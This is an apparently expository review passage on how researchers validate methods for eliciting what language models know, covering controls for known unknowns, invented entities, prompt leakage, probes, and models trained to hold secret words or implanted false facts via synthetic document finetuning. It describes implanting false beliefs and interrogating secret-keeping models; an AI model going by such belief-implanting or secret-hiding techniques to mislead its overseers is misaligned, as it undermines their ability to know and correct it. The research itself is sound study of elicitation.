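Better prompts can help a model answer as if its training had ended earlier. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate their assigned cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years. The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B on 900 historical events that it could date correctly, asking whether each event had ever occurred. When the assigned cutoff was at or before the event, the correct answer was no. Llama succeeded 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the improved one, so about one answer in ten still drew on knowledge that it was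 supposed to ignore. But telling GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success on questions about causes, from 50.5% to 25.1%.

A model that perfectly obeys an instruction to act as if it doesn't know an answer still has that answer in its weights. An experimenter who labels the answer as unknown to the model would therefore record a false alarm when an elicitation method succeeds in bringing it out.

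### Clues in the grammar

Questions about events after the cutoff tend to be worded differently from questions about earlier events, so a method meant to detect missing knowledge can detect the wording instead. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, found this flaw in his own test of whether models decline questions that nobody can answer. In each of three subjects, the word "will" appeared in all 72 versions of the unanswerable questions and in none of the 24 answerable ones. A program that declined every question containing "will" would have got a perfect score.

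He therefore wrote 240 new items in which tense no longer gave the answer away.

| | Present tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 72 | 48 |
| Unanswerable | 54 | 66 |

Some questions in the future tense are answerable, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Some in the present tense are unanswerable, such as whether a die that somebody has rolled and covered shows a six. A model that relied on tense would decline the alarm question and answer the die question. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions, and it declined none of the 48 answerable future-tense items and all 54 unanswerable present-tense ones.

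The result depended on the prompt format. When the format did not allow reasoning, the same model and its variants declined only 20–28% of the 54 items. The new set may contain another clue, since its unanswerable questions often use words such as "fair", "hidden" and "covered". Most of the 54 items concern facts that somebody could check, such as what the covered die shows, so they are closer to known unknowns than a question about tomorrow's coin toss would be.

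Known unknowns based on news carry the same risk. If the main test asks who won an election and the control asks who will win one, a probe may be detecting only the tense. Putting every question in the past tense removes that cue, but a year such as 2026 is still an obvious cue. The best protection is to give identical questions to two models, one released before the event and one trained well after it, so that any clue in the wording is the same for both. Li and colleagues in effect did this with the questions from late 2024.

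### Asking the model what it knows

Some researchers screen events by asking the model about them. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) needed false claims that GPT-4o-mini, with its October 2023 cutoff, could not check against stored facts. For each of 20 news topics, they asked the model when the event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it, and which facts it could recall. They kept the eight topics that the model placed after its cutoff and about which it reported no facts, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore.

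In the second stage, they generated 800 false claims about those eight topics and asked the model to judge each one and name the basis for its verdict.

| Basis the model named | Claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known type of conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Specific facts recalled from training | 1 |

The second stage improves on checking dates alone because it showed that the model could reject nearly half the claims without knowing anything about the event. For example, the model needs no news from 2024 to doubt that the World Economic Forum implants microchips. It had no reliable basis for judging only 17% of the claims about the forum's 2024 meeting, compared with 55–63% for four of the other topics.

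Both stages rest on the model's own reports, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, and GPT-4o-mini's reports about its own knowledge are unreliable. It gave Pęzik and colleagues a cutoff two years earlier than the one its developer states. It also told Guo and colleagues that it knew nothing reliable about Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government that the Heritage Foundation started in 2022, well before the model's cutoff. Some of the true claims Guo and colleagues used about the project also predate the cutoff, such as the name of its first director. Asking the model for that name several times, in different wordings, would have been a better test than asking whether it knew about the topic.

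Gemini 2.5 Flash has a training cutoff of January 2025, after most of the events, yet it reported no basis for judging 105 of the 240 false claims in the main experiment, almost as many as GPT-4o-mini's 108. Guo and colleagues explain that the claims were machine-written and had never circulated, so a model can know all about an event and still have no basis for judging an invented claim about it. A "no basis" label is therefore weak evidence that the event itself is a known unknown.

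## Do invented people, places and terms give reliable examples of what a model does not know?

Events from after a model's release are scarce while the model is new, but experimenters can invent as many people, places and terms as they need. If an experimenter makes up a river and asks which sea it flows into, no existing model can have learned the answer. But the name must also be new to the model, the model must be unable to guess the answer, and the name shouldn't reveal that the question belongs to the control set.

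### Making up concepts in bulk

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 invented concepts out of real ones. For technical terms, their software cuts real words apart and joins the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then puts these invented words in place of about half the words in a real term, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events, conferences and creative works, it combines phrases that recur in many names, such as "Battle for", with rarer words, such as "Wagner", to get "Battle for Wagner".

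The software then discards every candidate whose exact name appears in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code. It checks four styles of capitalisation for each name.

The questions vary in difficulty. The easiest ask whether the thing exists. Harder ones assume it exists and ask what it means, when it began or where it happened. For some terms, there are also questions about why they have that name, what their advantages are and what they most resemble.

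Two fluent English speakers rated invented concepts and rare real ones for plausibility and specificity. They rated the invented terms about as plausible and specific as the real ones. The invented entities were as plausible as real ones but significantly less specific. The raters did not judge whether the concepts exist, so that label depends on the corpus search.

The table gives the hallucination rates of five of the 21 models on about 1,000 invented terms. A judge model counted each reply as a hallucination unless the tested model abstained.

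| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where did it originate or happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |

Because the rates vary this much, an experimenter can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on one model or kind of question applies to another. Larger models don't always do better either. Llama 3 70B hallucinated a meaning for 50.9% of the terms, almost twice as often as the 8B version. Reasoning models hallucinated more than others on questions that presuppose the invented thing exists, but gpt-oss-20b did so less often when it reasoned for longer.

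A model may also abstain on invented concepts because it is cautious in general. The models that abstained most on invented concepts, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Abstention on invented concepts correlated much more strongly with abstention on rare real concepts (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322). Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in studies of hallucination. The same result is a problem for elicitation experiments, because a probe might pass the control by detecting unfamiliar names and then miss whatever the model has stored about rare but real things.

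### When "doesn't exist" is the wrong label

An invented name can match or resemble the name of something real. A corpus search will miss the real thing if it was named after the corpus ends, in 2023 for this version of Dolma, or if web pages use a slightly different name for it. For example, a model asked about the "Battle for Wagner" could reasonably describe the Union attack on Fort Wagner in South Carolina in 1863, but the scoring would count its reply as a hallucination. Near misses like this could be one reason why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 29.3% of existence questions about invented entities but only 2.8% of those about invented terms.

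The search is most convincing when it covers the data that the model was trained on. Jung and Gonen therefore included OLMo-7B, whose original training used the same version of Dolma. For that model, the search shows that the exact name was missing from the original training data, but it does not rule out that the name appeared in the data used for later fine-tuning. Invented names also become less reliable once they are published, because newer models may train on them. Generating new names for each experiment avoids this problem.

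A model can work out what some invented names mean. For example, PhantomBench includes the term "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a reasonable reading and not a made-up fact. Questions about meaning are therefore poor examples of what a model does not know when the name combines real words. Questions about dates and places are safer, unless the name contains the answer.

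People and places from famous fiction are poor examples of what a model does not know. Hogwarts doesn't exist, but a model trained on web text can probably answer questions about who founded it. A known unknown should be something absent from the model's training data, and whether a thing exists is only indirect evidence of that.

### Changing only the name

Questions about invented things may differ from ordinary trivia in subject, length and style, as well as in whether the thing exists. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) avoids this by changing only the name. For example, "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?"

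The questions came from Natural Questions, a public set of real queries, and the invented names came from the dataset that Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) describe in *FictionalQA*. The language model Kimi K3 replaced a name in each question with an invented one of the same type. Automatic rules rejected questions that had changed too much, and Kimi K3 then checked that the invented name did not belong to anything real and notable, that the question was well formed and that only the name differed. Of 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions, 767 remained.

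To test whether pairing real and invented questions matters, Itai and colleagues averaged the activations of Qwen3-4B over 64 real questions and 64 invented ones and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activations should make the model abstain more, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. The difference computed from paired questions had a consistently larger effect than one computed from unrelated questions, probably because the latter also reflects differences in style and subject. However, they measured the effect on other paired questions, which favors the difference computed from pairs.

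Pairing questions about real and invented novels doesn't remove the difference in fame. *Pride and Prejudice* is one of the best-known novels in English, so a probe trained on such pairs may learn to separate famous names from unfamiliar ones. A third version of each question, about a little-known real novel, would show whether the probe had learned this.

The swap can also leave part of a question real. For example, the film in "Who plays Susie Trenton in 'When We First Met'?" exists. Qwen3-4B reasoned that Susie Trenton was not one of the main characters it remembered. If it did remember the cast, it rejected the name because of something it knew, so the question is not a clean example of ignorance. Kimi K3 both wrote and checked the pairs, so the check would miss a real but obscure novel called *Starlight Reverie* if Kimi K3 had never come across it.

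### Names that sound invented

A model may decline a question because the name sounds made up, without using any stored knowledge. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 questions for *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, covering obviously invented names, plausible invented names, and real names as controls. The table shows Gemma 2 2B's results before they intervened on the model.

| Kind of question | Example | Questions | Result |
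|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented name | What is the capital of Karvistan? | 30 | Refused 40% |
| Plausible invention | Who signed the Treaty of Valmora? | 30 | Refused 13% |
| Well-known real fact | What is the capital of France? | 25 | 100% correct |
| Obscure real fact | What is the capital of Nauru? | 20 | 100% correct |
| Odd-sounding real name | What is the capital of Vanuatu? | 10 | 60% correct |

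An experimenter who used only the obvious inventions would conclude that the model makes up an answer 60% of the time, compared with 87% for one who used only the plausible inventions. The sound of the names may not fully explain this difference, because the questions in the two groups are not paired and many of the plausible inventions involve dates, numbers or institutions, which may make a model more willing to answer. "Valmora" also sounds almost as invented as "Karvistan", and Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their groups are not sharp.

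The odd-sounding real names test for the opposite error, treating something real as fake. The model refused none of the 55 questions about real things, so its four failures on the ten odd-sounding names were wrong answers. Ten questions are too few for a precise figure, and the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A better control would use more such names and ask only about facts the model has already shown it knows when asked in several wordings.

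A probe's results can also depend on the form of a name. On a separate set of 50 invented and 50 real names, a probe told the two groups apart perfectly from the fifth of the model's 26 layers onwards. But the size of the vector that represents the name at the model's input, before any layer has processed it, was enough to separate them with 83% accuracy. At least some of the signal therefore comes from the name itself and not from a search of what the model knows.

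Galeone and colleagues reply that one of the model's attention heads (a component that passes information between words) also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This suggests that the signal tracks how familiar the model is with a name. But a model can be familiar with a name without knowing the fact the question is about.

Probes and answers can suggest opposite things about the same invented questions. Gemma made up answers to about 70% of the invented questions, even though the probe separated them perfectly from the real ones. A confident answer about the invented country Karvistan is therefore weak evidence that the model mistook it for a real one.

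### Details that a name gives away

Using invented people to control what a model knows predates these tests. To test unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers, and fine-tuned models on them. Because the authors appeared nowhere else, the researchers knew the source of every fact to be removed. They also trained comparison models on only some of the authors. A model trained on 180 of them has never seen the other 20, so the dataset supplies both facts the model has been taught and facts in the same style that it does not know.

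The prompt required GPT-4 to base each author's name on their birthplace, gender and year of birth. A model asked where Carmen Montenegro was born can therefore guess a Spanish-speaking country from the name, and guesses like this may often be right.

The details a language model invents can also be predictable. In a first version of the dataset, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980, with 1975 by far the most common year, and their book titles often contained words like "echoes" and "whispers". Another model with the same tendencies could guess these details. Maini and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing the authors' attributes in advance and taking words for the titles from real books.

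Even so, Llama 2 7B scored 0.364 on the questions before it had been trained on any of the invented authors, and 0.985 afterwards. The score, ROUGE-L recall, is the share of the words in the reference answer that the model's answer reproduces in the same order. For example, if the reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction," a model that gives the same sentence with "Romance" instead of "Historical Fiction" scores 0.8, because eight of the ten words match. The 0.364 is therefore a floor for this scoring method, not the share of facts the model knew before training.

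Kirchenbauer and colleagues screen for facts that a model could guess. GPT-4o wrote their documents about fictional events, then answered each question with and without the document in the prompt. Their multiple-choice tests used only questions that it could not answer without the document. This is a demanding filter, because a model should be at least as good as others at guessing its own inventions. An experimenter who studies a different model should still repeat the check on that model.

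### When training breaks the control

Training a model on some invented material may change how it answers questions about other invented material. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two thirds of their fictional events and tested it with four-option questions. Its accuracy rose on those events and almost as much on the remaining third, which it had never seen. Training on ordinary web text alone did not have this effect.

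The model may have learned what GPT-4o's inventions tend to look like, or the events may overlap more than the researchers intended. Either way, the unseen events had become easier to guess. If an experimenter trains a model on some invented facts and uses others from the same source as examples of what the model does not know, the experimenter has to measure the guessing rate on the trained model.

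SDF also makes models more credulous about invented things in general, which Sutradhar and Roger measure with a completion test. They give the model the text "Is the Ondari River real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of the next word being "real" and "fictional":

*p* = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The test averages *p* over three wordings and three system prompts, with reasoning switched off. It covers 24 invented things, each matched with a real thing of the same type. For example, the invented Ondari River is matched with the real Irrawaddy River. The reality separation is the average *p* for real things minus the average for invented ones. It is 1 if the model distinguishes them perfectly and 0 if it can't distinguish them at all.

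| Model (based on Qwen3-8B) | Average *p*, real things | Average *p*, invented things | Reality separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The whole loss came from the models accepting invented things, not from doubting real ones. Prompt-conditioned SDF, the version with the tag, caused a much smaller loss. Its training data also included true facts and ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, which may have helped. With only 24 pairs, the 95% intervals for the original model (0.848 to 0.995) and the prompt-conditioned model (0.755 to 0.916) overlap, so the prompt-conditioned model may have lost very little. The interval for ordinary SDF (0.534 to 0.705) is well below both.

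An experimenter who checked an edited model with well-known fictional names would have missed most of this damage and could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong. When Sutradhar and Roger used names like Hogwarts and the Tyrell Corporation in place of unknown names, ordinary SDF lowered the separation only from 0.992 to 0.925.

Ordinary instruction training can also change a measurement. Galeone and colleagues scored activations by whether they favoured cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". In Gemma 2 2B, real names scored as more uncertain than invented ones before instruction training. The order reversed afterwards, so a threshold chosen on one version would be badly wrong on the other.

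Suppose a method reports knowledge on 60% of the test questions and never misses one the model can answer. If it also reports knowledge on 20% of questions about invented things, the model knows an estimated (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 50% of the answers. If the experimenter measured the 20% before SDF and the rate rose to 45% afterwards, the correct estimate is 27%. The experimenter therefore needs to run the invented questions on the edited model. Also running them on a matched control model would show how much of the increase comes from SDF in general and how much from the particular fact.

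## Is the model recalling a fact or working it out from the prompt?

Suppose an experimenter has implanted in a model the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and the model gives that temperature when interrogated. It may have recalled the figure, or it may have worked it out from what the interrogator wrote.

### How prompts give answers away

A question can imply its answer, as "Why do professional bakers now use such hot ovens for cakes?" implies a temperature above the usual 350°F. Answer options can narrow the choice, since a model that rules out 150°F and 900°F as absurd has only two of four left. Examples in the prompt can set a pattern, such as temperatures for bread and biscuits that are all 100°F too high. An earlier turn may also have mentioned 450°F, perhaps as the interrogator's own guess.

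A model can also work out an answer from other facts it has learned. If it is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, it can write down 1989, recall that Camilo José Cela won that year, and answer correctly without having stored any direct link between Swift and Cela.

A model can guess a fact from a clue as small as a name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows where she was born or because the name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as examples of recall. The model probably relied on such clues for 510 of these facts, and 365 were probably too obscure for it to have memorised (the two groups may overlap).

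A model can give the same answer to several rewordings of a question without having memorised the fact. Saynova and colleagues also asked about made-up people, whom no model can have memorised, and kept an answer only if it was among the model's top three in at least five paraphrases. They still collected 8,414 answers that passed this test from Llama 2 7B, all of which could be traced to a clue in the name or the wording.

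### Conclusions that training only implied

A model can sometimes answer correctly without writing out any steps, even when neither the prompt nor any training document states the answer. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues went further and fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city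 as Paris and answer other questions about it. Cywiński and colleagues place their Taboo and gender models in the same category, because no training document states the secret.

Models differ in their ability to draw inferences from facts they learned earlier. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about fictitious chatbots to infer which one had produced a set of example replies, but GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so. These inferences can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) that models learn to associate concepts whether or not one causes the other, and that this explains both their correct deductions from new facts and some of their false ones.

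Evans allows that the model may have worked out that the city was Paris either during training or in the forward pass, the run through the model's layers that produces the next fragment of text. If it did so during training, the weights already held the conclusion before anyone asked; otherwise, they held only the premises.

A useful sign that a model already knew a conclusion is that the conclusion affects its behavior when nobody asks about it. Pangolin's German replies and the Taboo models' hints meet this test, so it is reasonable to say those models knew the conclusions behind them. It is much harder to argue that a model knew who won the literature prize in Taylor Swift's birth year before it read the question. An experimenter can record that the model knows her birth year and that year's winner, and can combine them, without calling the combination stored knowledge.

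### Two facts learned separately

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested whether models can combine facts they have never seen together. The researchers invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the two facts in each pair from separate documents, with each fact worded 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, training also included a question that required both facts, so that the models could learn to combine them. The researchers then asked the same kind of question about the other 243 pairs, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

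The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer the combined questions immediately, their accuracy was at chance. The result changed when the facts came from a different source.

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning documents | Chance |
| The same fine-tuning document | Above chance |
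| The prompt, among ten unrelated chains | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from ordinary training | About 20% |

The last row is the best evidence that models can combine separately learned facts internally. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B a fictional person's favourite programming language, for example Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. Because the person is invented, the model could not have memorised the answer.

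A later study, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), suggests why fine-tuned facts are hard to use. Shi taught models changed facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person, and asked for that country's head of state. The models could state the new fact 97–100% of the time. But in the middle layers, where the model looks up the head of state, its representation of "the country she is a citizen of" was still closer to the old country in most cases. When Shi replaced that representation with the model's representation of the new country, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 0.21–0.28 to 0.54–0.55.

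Shi then added a term to the training objective that makes the phrase resemble the new country from the start. This raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real things from 0.17 to 0.49, compared with 0.67 when the question named the real thing directly. A model can therefore fail a two-hop test even when the implanted fact is firmly in its weights, so the failure shouldn't count against labeling the fact "known".

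Models are also much better at combining facts from the prompt than facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested models on chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, with questions such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. In one condition, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, so the models couldn't rely on memory. In another, the models had to recall the facts, and the researchers kept only chains whose individual facts the model knew. Without written reasoning, the three models they focus on answered every two-step question correctly from the prompt, but only 37–64% from memory.

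On chains of six facts, the models scored 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both sources, they scored 36–71%, far more than the other two scores combined. Each source evidently makes the other more useful, so subtracting a model's prompt-only score from its score with both doesn't show how much it recalled.

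Newer models are better at combining facts from memory. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions like which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He designed them so that always giving the most likely answer would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, while the older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, but he thinks there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

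Gemini counted from 1 to 300 before answering, and this filler raised its scores. Without it, the model got 46% of the two-step questions right. The boost doesn't show whether the model worked out the answers or recalled them, because *Thinking to Recall* found that meaningless filler also improved the recall of single facts.

### Removing or changing the context

The simplest control is to ask again without the material that might contain the clue. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did this with their fictional events, and *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) does it to find questions that a model can answer only by reading a document. A judge model scores the answers with and without the document against a list of criteria. The team keeps a question if the model meets at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and if the scores differ by at least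 40 points. Almost a third of the questions failed this check at first.

An experimenter who wants to study recall needs questions that the model answers about as well without the document in the prompt. But some clues can't be removed, such as the name in a question about where Astrid Lindgren was born.

The experimenter can instead test for recall by changing the facts. The AllSpark Team renamed the entities and altered the numbers in its documents. With no document in the prompt, one model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly, but it scored almost zero after the team rewrote the standard. If the wording of the questions had given the answers away, the model should have done about as well on the rewritten version, so its perfect score came from memory.

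A more direct test puts a false answer in the prompt. If the prompt says that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, a model that answers "Warsaw" must be drawing on its weights. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) ran this test on 31 models. Without the false statement, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters (weights) got at least 85% of capitals right. When the prompt included the false statement, the 31 models gave the true capital only 30% of the time on average.

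The researchers also measured what each model knew when nothing in the prompt contradicted it. On questions about who wrote a book, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models recalled no authors at all. Those models followed the false statement in the prompt because they had no stored answer.

The result also depends heavily on the prompt. In Qwen3-14B, the share of answers from memory differed by 95 percentage points between an ordinary question and the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Pythia 2.8B, putting 128 tokens of text about plant cells between a false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In several Qwen3 and Ministral models, similar filler made the true answer more common.

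Earlier studies disagreed widely on how often models keep a stored answer when the prompt contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares one study in which models kept their stored answer 47% of the time with another in which they followed the prompt 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence in the prompt, since the first study only swapped a name and the second supplied fluent false passages. This kind of test can therefore confirm that a model knows a fact, but a model that follows the prompt may still know it.

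### Random secrets and matched controls

Experimenters who train their own models can keep the prompt fixed and vary the weights. They train several copies of a model on documents that are identical except for a secret word, which they assign to each copy at random. A clue in the prompt would push every copy towards the same answer, so it can't explain correct answers from all of them. If six copies are trained on six different words, randomly matching the words to the copies has a 1 in 720 chance of getting all six right.

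Cywiński and colleagues used a version of this design, with three Taboo words and male and female versions of the gender model. A prompt that makes any model say "female" scores 100% on the female version and 0% on the male version, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing.

A matched control model measures how much can be inferred from the clues alone. In the same study, a smaller model tried to guess the secret from a conversation alone, as a baseline, or from the conversation plus a list of words read from the secret-keeper's activations. As a control, the researchers replaced that list with one from the original model. The control list didn't help the guesser and sometimes misled it. The exception was the Base64 model, because the original could already read some of the code.

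Suppose an interrogation prompt gets the right answer from 70% of models that hold a secret and from 45% of control models that don't. The control models have nothing to recall, so only the 25-point difference is evidence of recall. If the prompt's clues help both groups equally, the earlier correction for guessing gives a recovery rate of 0.25 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 45%.

Even the 25-point difference is uncertain if the experiment is small. Its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 55 points with 20 models in each group, and from 12 to 38 with 100 in each.

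Control models need to get identical prompts, which is difficult in a conversation because each question may depend on the previous reply. For example, a model whose secret word is "gold" might mention wedding rings, the interrogator might then ask about jewellery, and after a few turns anyone could guess the word. The experimenter can paste the conversation up to that point into a control model. If the control also says "gold", the final answer is no evidence of recall. The first mention of wedding rings may still be evidence if control models rarely mention them unprompted.

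Copies of the model with other secrets are often better controls than the untouched original, because they have had the same kind of training. With 20 Taboo models, each one has 19 such controls, so the experimenter doesn't need to train any more.

### Tracing an answer to the trained weights

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, compare a model with its earlier self while it reads a single prompt. They switch between the weights from before and after fine-tuning as the model processes each token. For a component *c* of the model at token *t*,

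weights used = fine-tuned weights if *γ* = 1, original weights if *γ* = 0

where the experimenter sets *γ* separately for every component and token. The prompt stays the same throughout, so if the right answer appears only when certain fine-tuned weights are in use, the prompt can't have supplied it alone.

The researchers fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 invented records about films and their actors. In one version, they used real films and actors but shuffled the pairings, so that Keanu Reeves appears in *The Departed* with Meryl Streep. A model can't guess these pairings from what it already knows. They then gave the models a sentence naming one actor and had them complete it with the co-star.

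Fine-tuned weights mattered at the first actor's name, where the model can attach the new information to the actor, and at the last token before the answer, where it can look that information up. Using fine-tuned weights only in those two places recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough.

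To separate knowledge of the facts from the general skill of completing such sentences, the researchers also trained a control model on the pairings in one direction only. A model that has learned "Herzog starred with Cage" usually can't complete the sentence when it starts with Cage, so the control knew the format but not the answer. The last-token lookup worked with most of the control's attention weights, which move information between tokens. The pairings depended mainly on the final layers' feedforward networks, which process each token separately, and on the matrix that passes on the attention results. This fits Shi's finding that fine-tuning stores new facts close to the output.

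Nief and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct token was among the model's top five, which is a lenient standard. When they trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after the model, the two places mattered in the same way, but either place alone was less effective than with the invented records. The method also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the fact, so it can trace knowledge that an experimenter has added but not a fact that the model learned in its original training.

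## Can an elicitation method supply the answer that it seems to find?

Some elicitation methods, such as probing and fine-tuning, involve training, usually on labelled answers. The right answer may therefore come from the labels, and the experimenter may credit the model with knowledge that the training supplied.

### Probes that learn the task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, which gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same throughout the data. If "run" gets label 17, it keeps that label as both a noun and a verb. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy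 on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo knows. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit what probes can memorise, did not reliably help.

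An experimenter can also run a control task on a truth probe. Suppose the data contain ten statements about each of 500 cities, divided at random between training and test. The control task gives each city a random label, "true" or "false", which all ten of its statements share. If the probe scores 92% with the real labels and 88% with the random ones, it may mostly be memorising each city's label. If no city appears in both training and test, memorised labels don't help on the test set. Every probe then scores about 50% on the random labels, so selectivity, the difference between the two scores, adds nothing to the ordinary score.

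High selectivity also doesn't rule out shortcuts. A probe could read a city's size from the activations and label every large city a capital. It would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even if the model did not represent which cities are capitals. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

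Low selectivity can also be misleading. Activations contain the identity of the word, so a probing method that reads them well can also do well on a control task, where the labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective method.

Newer control tasks target particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so that they could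 learn only from position. The real probes beat the control probes' AUROC by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for a truth probe could shuffle the labels within each topic, so that the control probe could learn only how often statements on that topic are true.

### Random directions

A linear probe scores a statement by how far its activation lies along a direction. Some methods find a direction without labels, but they don't determine which end means "true". In their work on quirky models, Mallen and colleagues settle this by checking the direction on labelled examples and reversing it if its AUROC is below 0.5.

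Reversing directions that score below 0.5 can produce a good score by itself. Suppose the AUROCs of random directions are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, with an average of 0.5. Reversing those below 0.5 puts them all between 0.5 and 0.8, with an average of 0.65. If the experimenter also tries 20 directions and keeps the best, the expected score is about 0.79, even though the directions were random.

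Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions, chose each one's sign on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. They found that directions that separate true from false reasonably well are fairly common. A probing method should have to beat a high percentile of random directions whose sign and layer are chosen with the same labelled data.

### Probes trained without labels

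A probe trained without labels can't learn the answers from them, but it may find something other than knowledge. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It takes yes-or-no questions and records the activations for both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives these the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimises

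(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident. CCS often worked well with very few examples, which the 2022 study took as a sign that truth is a salient feature of the activations.

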